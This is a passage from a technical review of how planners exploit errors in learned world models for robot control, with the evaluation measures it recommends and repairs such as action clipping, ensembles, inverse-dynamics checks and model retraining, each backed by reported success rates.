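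A learned test environment is also a world model and can make the same mistakes as the one under test. A second model trained on the Wall data, with its faulty position labels, would probably also predict half the true movement, so CEM's oversized plans would appear to succeed in it. The test is more informative if the second model was trained on different data, but both training sets may still lack examples of the unusual actions that a planner finds.

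*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely success in a learned environment matches success on a real robot. The environment generates views from several cameras together with the robot's joint positions. The researchers ran three policies on four tasks, both in this environment and on the real robot, which gave 12 pairs of success rates.

| Test environment | Pearson correlation with real success | Spearman correlation |
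|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| CtrlWorld | 0.33 | 0.26 |

With only 12 pairs, the Pearson correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true value from about 0.83 to 0.99. The corresponding range for Cosmos 3 Nano is about 0.16 to 0.90. The real success rates are also noisy, because they come from only about 17 trials per pair, or 200 in total. A vision-language model judged the generated attempts, so its mistakes also affect the comparison.

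These environments have a known fault called interaction hallucination, in which the robot misses an object but the generated video shows a successful lift. Wang, Yan and colleagues attribute it to training data with too few failures, so they added recordings of missed grasps from a physics simulator. The Pearson correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.95, but ProWorld overestimated poor policies less. According to their fitted lines, a policy that never succeeds on the real robot would score about 18% in ProWorld without the added failures and about 11% with them.

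Nobody had optimized the tested policies against ProWorld, so the 12 pairs don't show how often a planner would find missed grasps that ProWorld wrongly predicts as successful lifts.

### What a physics simulator leaves untested

A physics simulator's rules can be wrong even though it does not learn from the planner's data. For example, the released code for Wall contains two versions of the agent's movement that differ by a factor of two. In one test, Zhang and Li had the JEPA-WM checkpoint choose among 12 recorded action sequences. It ranked the best one first in 50.8% of cases under one version and 62.5% under the other, with the same model and predicted costs.

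Real robots face problems that a simulator usually simplifies or omits. Cameras shift, lighting changes, motors respond late, and objects slip or bend in ways the simulator's contact model does not reproduce. Most of the models discussed here also learned from the same simulator they were tested in, so even an unusual plan produces images in a visual style the model was trained on. A plan that succeeds in the simulator may fail on a robot for any of these reasons.

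Simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Jia and colleagues found that two world models trained on recordings of real robots failed in the RoboCasa simulated kitchen because they scored plans poorly. They might rank plans better on images from the kind of robot they were trained on, so this result can't show how often their plans would fail on that kind of robot.

Regret, coverage and executed rank correlations are hard to measure on a robot because the robot usually can't return to exactly the same state for each of dozens of candidates. It is much easier to execute one plan without replanning, return the objects by hand to roughly where they were, and run a second episode with replanning.

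### What to report

An evaluation that can detect exploitation needs at least four results on the same set of problems.

| Result | What to state with it |
|---|---|
| Imagined success | The predicted cost or decoder output that counts as reaching the goal |
| Success of one plan | The length of the plan, and whether the agent executes the elites' mean or the top-scored candidate |
| Success with replanning | The number of actions between plans, the maximum number of plans and the length of each search |
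| Success by search length | The number of candidates per iteration, and the success of the plan after each iteration |

An evaluator can set the threshold for imagined success by encoding real frames from successful and failed attempts and finding the latent cost that best separates them. If no cost separates them well, the cost function is poor, and a low predicted cost is weak evidence of success.

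If imagined success is much higher than success when a single plan is executed without replanning, the model overestimates how well the selected plans work. If success falls as the search gets longer while the predicted cost also falls, the planner is probably exploiting the model, and the adversarial rate measures how many problems solved by a shorter search are lost by a longer one. If success keeps rising, the shorter searches were too short. A large gap between executing one plan and replanning means that the agent depends heavily on correcting itself.

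An evaluator who executes the final candidates can also report coverage, the success of the top-scored candidate and a random candidate, and the results of the control that scores real outcomes.

Results for a single plan are hard to compare between papers that use different settings. With DINO-WM on PointMaze, CEM solved all 50 problems in Tian and colleagues' tests using one plan per problem, but only 75% of 144 in Zhang and Li's. The two groups used different checkpoints, problems and plan lengths.

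Testing on fewer problems gives a less precise result. Zhang and Li's 77.1% for one plan on PointMaze has a 95% interval of 69.6% to 83.2%. With 50 episodes, the interval would be about 64% to 86%, which is still narrow enough to detect a decline as large as the one on Wall. Executing the plan after each of 30 iterations on 50 problems takes 1,500 runs, compared with the 57,600 that Jia and colleagues needed to execute 900 candidates on each of 64 problems.

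## Ways to keep a planner within what its model can predict

If a planner's adversarial rate is high, one can change its search, its cost function, the actions it searches over, or the world model. Each repair stops only some bad plans. Most of the evidence comes from recent preprints on small simulated tasks, so the gains may not carry over to real robots.

### Stopping early and limiting the actions

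The simplest fix is to stop the search before its plans get worse. Tian and colleagues used separate problems to choose a stopping point for each task, then applied it to the test problems. The success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.56 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.68 on Cube, and stayed at 0.77 on TwoRoom.

Choosing when to stop the search requires executing plans, because the predicted cost keeps falling after the plans start getting worse. The same stopping point also has to work for every problem, although CEM finds and loses working plans at different times on different problems. Stopping early can't help when the search finds a bad plan at the start.

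Another simple repair is to clip every sampled action to the range of the training data.

| Task | Success, unlimited | Success, clipped | Adversarial rate, unlimited | Adversarial rate, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.52 | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.61 | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.70 | 7% | 1% |

On TwoRoom, clipping nearly eliminated adversarial plans but also lowered the success rate. These results imply that the planner found a working plan at some iteration for about 71% of the problems with clipping, compared with 82.5% without it. Clipping apparently ruled out some plans that work.

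On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range before clipping. The adversarial plans combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. Clipping can't prevent this because it limits each action separately, while the recordings contain only some combinations of actions. Suppose the gripper in the recordings always closes around the cube before it lifts. A plan might close it above the cube and then lift. Every command is within range, but the recordings don't contain this sequence, so the model may predict that the cube rises too.

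Unfamiliar action sequences can vastly outnumber familiar ones. If a fifth of the permitted actions are familiar at each of a plan's five blocks, only 1 in 3,125 permitted plans is familiar throughout.

### Penalizing disagreement between models

A planner can also avoid plans whose outcome is uncertain. The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same recordings from different random starting weights. They tend to agree where the recordings determine the outcome and to disagree elsewhere. The planner then minimizes

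Ĉ(a) + λ · U(a)

where U(a) measures how much the models disagree about plan a, and λ sets how much this matters.

This idea is older than latent world models. PETS (Chua and colleagues, 2018) planned with an ensemble of models. In 2020, MOPO and MOReL used uncertainty when training a policy from a fixed dataset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues write that MOPO lowers the predicted return where the models disagree, and that MOReL ends a predicted trajectory once the uncertainty passes a threshold. They object that this caution limits how well an agent can generalize beyond its data.

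An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its members share. Tian and colleagues tested an ensemble on Wall by retraining four predictors and penalizing disagreement among these and the released predictor. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.61. This improvement is a little surprising, because the error came from faulty position labels in the shared training data. Perhaps the models disagreed about the oversized actions because those lay outside the training range, where each model extrapolates differently. If so, the penalty would help less against bad plans made of actions within that range.

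### Penalizing plans unlike the recordings

Boney and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments compared planners on simulated robots, used a denoising autoencoder instead. This is a network g that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded data, here from stretches of states and actions. It leaves a familiar stretch x almost unchanged and moves an unfamiliar one toward the recordings. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the best possible g satisfies

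g(x) − x = σ² ∇ log p(x)

where p is the probability density of the recordings with noise added. The network's correction therefore points toward more probable trajectories, and a planner can balance it against the predicted cost.

The autoencoder takes states and actions together, so it can flag an ordinary action in a state where nobody took it, which clipping misses. But an unfamiliar plan may still work, and the model may mispredict a familiar one. Penalizing unfamiliar latent states alone would probably not help the planners on Wall and Cube much, where novelty scores computed from the predictions barely separated failing plans from working ones.

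### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Inverse-dynamics checks test whether a plan's actions match the movements that the model predicts for them. The inverse-dynamics model G, which estimates the action between two consecutive latent states, learns from encoded real frames and the recorded actions, so it doesn't depend on the world model's predictions. *ACID* (2026) applies such a network to every step of a candidate plan and averages the mismatch over H steps:

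r(a) = (1/H) · Σ_t ‖a_t − G(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1})‖²

The planner then minimizes

Ĉ(a) + λ · (σ_C/σ_r) · r(a)

where σ_C and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch among the current candidates. CEM only ranks candidates, so a term's influence depends on how much it varies between them. If the predicted costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the mismatches 0.5, then λ = 0.07 gives r a weight of 1.4, and the weighted mismatches vary by 0.7, or 7% as much as the costs. The ratio changes during a search, so the planner recomputes it at every iteration.

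The table gives success rates with replanning for LeWM and for PLDM, the world model from Sobal and colleagues.

| World model | Task | CEM alone | CEM with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Cube | 70% | 74% |
| LeWM | Reacher | 76% | 88% |
| LeWM | Push-T | 96% | 100% |
| PLDM | Cube | 58% | 68% |
| PLDM | Reacher | 76% | 90% |
| PLDM | Push-T | 72% | 76% |

The check helped in all six cases, but every rate is a multiple of 2%, which would fit 50 episodes per rate. If so, a gain of 4 points is a difference of only two episodes. In two further tasks, a simulated arm pushed a rope or a pile of grains into a target shape. The remaining distance from the target fell from 1.38 to 0.56 for the rope and from 0.49 to 0.30 for the grains, but each task had only 10 trials.

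On Reacher, CEM with the check also needed far fewer candidates. With 30 per iteration, it succeeded in 82% of episodes using LeWM and 78% using PLDM, while CEM alone needed 300 to reach 76% with either model.

*ACID* assumes that the action taken between two consecutive observations can be inferred from them. It notes that this assumption weakens when the camera can't see everything relevant or when something other than the agent changes the scene.

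### Why only the sum of a block can be recovered

The assumption also fails when one prediction step covers several actions, as with the blocks of five in DINO-WM and LeWM. On Wall, where actions are displacements, an agent that moves one unit five times ends in the same place as one that moves five units and then waits. The latent states at the start and end of the block are the same in both cases, so they determine the sum of the actions, but no network can recover the individual actions from them.

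The best guess for the single actions is their average. Suppose the model predicts a movement of five units, so the network reads back (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and compare two blocks of planned actions:

| Planned block | Sum | Squared mismatch per action | Squared mismatch of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The first block produces the predicted movement, and the second moves the agent twice as far. A check on single actions still penalizes the first block more, whereas a check on the sums penalizes only the second.

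Tian and colleagues therefore replace a_t in the formula with the block's sum, s(a_t), and train the network to predict that sum. They call this the round-trip check. On TwoRoom, the network that predicts sums had an R² of 0.96 on held-out data, while one that predicts single actions had −0.04, no better than always guessing the mean. Making the single-action network more than twenty times larger barely helped.

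The check requires no change to the world model. Its network took 4.5 minutes to train on Wall and 15 minutes on Cube, and increased planning time by 0.2% on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

### Where the check helps and where it lowers success

The next table compares CEM alone with both versions of the check. The versions differ only in whether they compare single actions or sums and in how much weight they give the mismatch.

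| Setting | CEM alone | Check on single actions | Check on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, one plan | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Cube, one plan | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| TwoRoom, one plan | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Wall, with replanning | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Cube, with replanning | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom, with replanning | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

On Wall, the round-trip check lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10% and came close to the 0.82 that Tian and colleagues reached by correcting the position labels. With replanning, it added almost nothing on Wall, where the released procedure already avoids or corrects most bad plans.

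They chose the round-trip check's weight separately for each task, but kept the weights from *ACID* for single actions. This doesn't explain the difference in single plans, because the check on sums still did better on all three tasks when the weights were equal.

Results for other combinations of planner, model and task varied much more. All of these are for single plans.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate without the check | Success without | Success with |
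|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
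| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check lowered success in all five cases with an adversarial rate of 8% or less. Some of these losses were small, such as four of 50 problems on PointMaze, but success with JEPA-WM on Push-T fell by 15 points. Tian and colleagues recommend against adding the check in such cases. Following that advice requires measuring the adversarial rate first.

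If the planner already returns good plans, a penalty can only do harm. A penalty can also be wrong for the task. In PointMaze, the sum of the actions in a block doesn't determine the next state, because the ball has inertia and a push at the start of the block moves it further by the end than the same push made later. Something similar may explain why Reacher gained only 4 points despite its high adversarial rate, since its actions are torques on the arm's joints.

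The check also misses errors that leave the plan consistent with its own prediction. Suppose the gripper closes beside the cube, but the model predicts that the cube moves with it. The predicted states show the gripper moving as commanded, so the network can infer the right actions from them, giving a mismatch of zero. *ACID* therefore goes too far in claiming that the mismatch is zero exactly when the prediction shows what the action really does.

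### Whether the search can exploit the check

A common objection is that the inverse-dynamics model is also a learned network with its own errors. Once its output is part of the planner's objective, the planner searches for plans that both networks get wrong. Carlini and Wagner showed a similar weakness in image classification in 2017, when they bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial images.

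In reply, a bad plan now has to satisfy two conditions instead of one. The planner still prefers a genuine plan to an adversarial one if

w · [r(adversarial) − r(genuine)] > Ĉ(genuine) − Ĉ(adversarial)

where w is the weight on the mismatch. The check therefore doesn't have to recognize every adversarial plan. It only has to add enough to the cost of the bad plan to outweigh the model's mistaken preference.

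Tian and colleagues repeated their comparison of predicted and true costs on Wall with the check in place. At iteration 20, 80% of a difference in the planner's cost carried over to the true cost, compared with 44% without the check, so the search was selecting much less on model error.

Doubling the search from 30 to 60 iterations lowered success on Wall from 0.76 to 0.65 with the check, the same 11-point loss as without it. One would expect this drop if the search had begun to exploit the combined cost, but success rates alone can't show that the inverse-dynamics model was at fault. On Cube and TwoRoom, the longer search changed success with the check by only a few points.

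Both papers also tested their checks only with planners that sample actions. A gradient planner would be a harder test because it can follow the slope of the check's errors directly.

### Searching over codes for realistic actions

*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the planner and its cost function but changes what the planner searches over. For a four-legged robot with eight joints, CEM starts by sampling unrelated commands for every joint at every step, which make the robot twitch rather than walk. The model was trained on recordings of coordinated movement, so it has to predict the effects of commands unlike any it has seen.

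They train three networks together with the image encoder:

1. An action encoder compresses four recorded actions into a code, given the current latent state.
2. An action decoder turns the code back into four actions, given the same state.
3. The predictor learns what follows from the code instead of from the actions.

An extra training loss makes the codes follow a standard Gaussian, the distribution CEM starts from. A random sample should therefore decode into movement like that in the recordings. The same code can stand for different actions in different states, because how a robot should move its legs depends on its pose.

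The gain is clearest on AntMaze, where the robot has to reach goals one to four maze cells away. The success rates are averages over three world models, including LeWM and PLDM.

| Distance to the goal | Search over actions | Search over codes |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 49% | 83% |
| Two cells | 0.4% | 38% |
| Three cells | 0% | 21% |
| Four cells | 0% | 6% |

On TwoRoom, Push-T, Cube and Reacher, average success rose from 87% to 92% for goals 20 steps away and from 42% to 62% for goals 80 steps away. The planner that searched over actions also worked in blocks of four, so looking further ahead doesn't explain the difference.

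Couso Coddou and colleagues give a bound for the model's expected error on the first candidates:

error on first candidates ≤ error on training codes + B · √(KL/2)

B is an upper limit on the error for any code. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the training codes in a given state differ from the planner's starting distribution. The last term is about 2% of B when KL is 0.001, but it exceeds B when KL is 3.5, which makes the bound useless.

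An experiment with LeWM supports this explanation. Without the extra loss, searching over codes was no better than searching over actions on Cube and clearly worse on the other three tasks. Starting CEM from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as these codes didn't fix this poor performance. With the loss, the model was no more accurate on the recordings, but it was usually more accurate on the planner's first candidates.

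The bound covers only those first candidates and one prediction step. As CEM narrows its search, it can move to codes that were rare in training. On TwoRoom with goals 80 steps away, a planner that kept the best of its first candidates succeeded in 94% of episodes, while CEM, which repeatedly refined its search over the same codes, succeeded in 69%. This gap is consistent with exploitation in the later iterations. As a next step, Couso Coddou and colleagues suggest keeping the search close to its starting distribution.

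Realistic actions can also be wrong for the agent's actual state. The action decoder uses the predicted state to decode every code after the first, so an early prediction error can produce actions suited to a different state.

### Retraining the model where the planner goes

Parthasarathy and colleagues started from DINO-WM and tried two ways of correcting the world model's errors. The other methods leave those errors in place or, like the codes, make the planner less likely to encounter them.

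The first method is to train the model on executed plans. A gradient planner finds actions that lead from the start of a recorded trajectory to its end, and these actions are then executed in the simulator. The planned actions and the resulting frames become new training data. If a plan exploited an error in the model, the model learns from this data what those actions really do.

The second needs no simulator. For each recorded step, they change the latent state z and the action a slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and then train the model f to predict the recorded next state z′ anyway:

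min_f E[ max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ]

The maximum is over small changes δ_z and δ_a. Training on these changes smooths the predictions, so the planner finds fewer places where a tiny change to an action greatly lowers the predicted cost. But it also teaches the model that a slightly different action has exactly the same effect. If the changes to the actions are large, training could in principle teach the model to ignore the actions.

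The table shows success rates for single plans with CEM and the gradient planner Adam.

| Task | Planner | Original model | Trained on executed plans | Trained on altered recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Adam | 54% | 52% | 82% |
| Push-T | CEM | 78% | 90% | 94% |
| PointMaze | Adam | 24% | 14% | 70% |
| PointMaze | CEM | 90% | 62% | 88% |
| Wall | Adam | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| Wall | CEM | 32% (74% as published) | 54% | 30% |

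Training on altered recordings clearly helped Adam, but its effect on CEM varied. On Wall, both kinds of training made CEM much worse than the published baseline of 74%. But compared with the 32% that Parthasarathy and colleagues could reproduce, one kind helped and the other made little difference.

Training the world model on executed plans lowered the success rate of the cross-entropy method (CEM) on PointMaze by 28 percentage points. The executed plans came from a gradient planner, so they may not have covered the errors that CEM finds. With replanning, however, CEM succeeded more often with the model trained on executed plans (96%) than with the original (90%).

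These success rates don't measure how much exploitation either method prevented. Smoother predictions also help a gradient planner avoid getting stuck at poor solutions, which could account for much of Adam's improvement. Retraining produces a new model with new errors, so the planner would need testing again.

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) alters actions in the opposite direction. It looks for a nearby action for which the model's predicted outcome is closer to the recorded outcome than its prediction for the recorded action. A planner might wrongly prefer such an action. The training loss penalizes the model when these alternatives have a lower average error than the recorded actions.

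With LeWM, this penalty raised success from 67% to 72% on Reacher, from 81% to 83.2% on Push-T and from 59% to 65% on Cube. It applies to the average over a batch of training examples, so a few badly misleading actions can remain if the model handles the others well. It also covers only actions close to the recorded ones.

### Correcting the model with preferences

When new executions are too expensive or dangerous, people might still be able to recognize an impossible prediction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed RENEW to use such judgments. A person sees two transitions and picks the more realistic one. If the model gives the two transitions probabilities p₁ and p₂, the training loss treats the chance that the person picks the first as

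p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

For example, if two transitions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the model predicts a 75% chance that the person picks the first. If the person picks the second, training raises its probability relative to the first.

Each such choice contains little information, so training a model from scratch took about a million of them to match or beat training on 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and uses an ensemble of three models to select the states where their predictions disagree most.

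In simulated mazes, it used 1,600 judgments to repair models that had each learned from 500 transitions.

| Maze size | Correct transitions before repair | After judgments from random states | After RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The choice of states also matters because training on judgments can make the model's existing predictions worse. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on judgments from random states raised the prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026.

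In the experiments, a program that knew the true transitions made every judgment without mistakes, and no people took part. The experiments also measured the accuracy of predictions, not the success of executed plans, so they don't show how many exploitable errors remained, and even one may be enough to make a plan fail.

People could probably spot an agent walking through a wall, but the error on Wall would be much harder to see. The agent moves in a plausible direction and stops in a plausible place, but it travels only half as far as it should. To notice this, a person would have to know how far each command should move the agent. An ensemble might not select those transitions for judgment either, because every model trained on the same faulty labels could make the same mistake.
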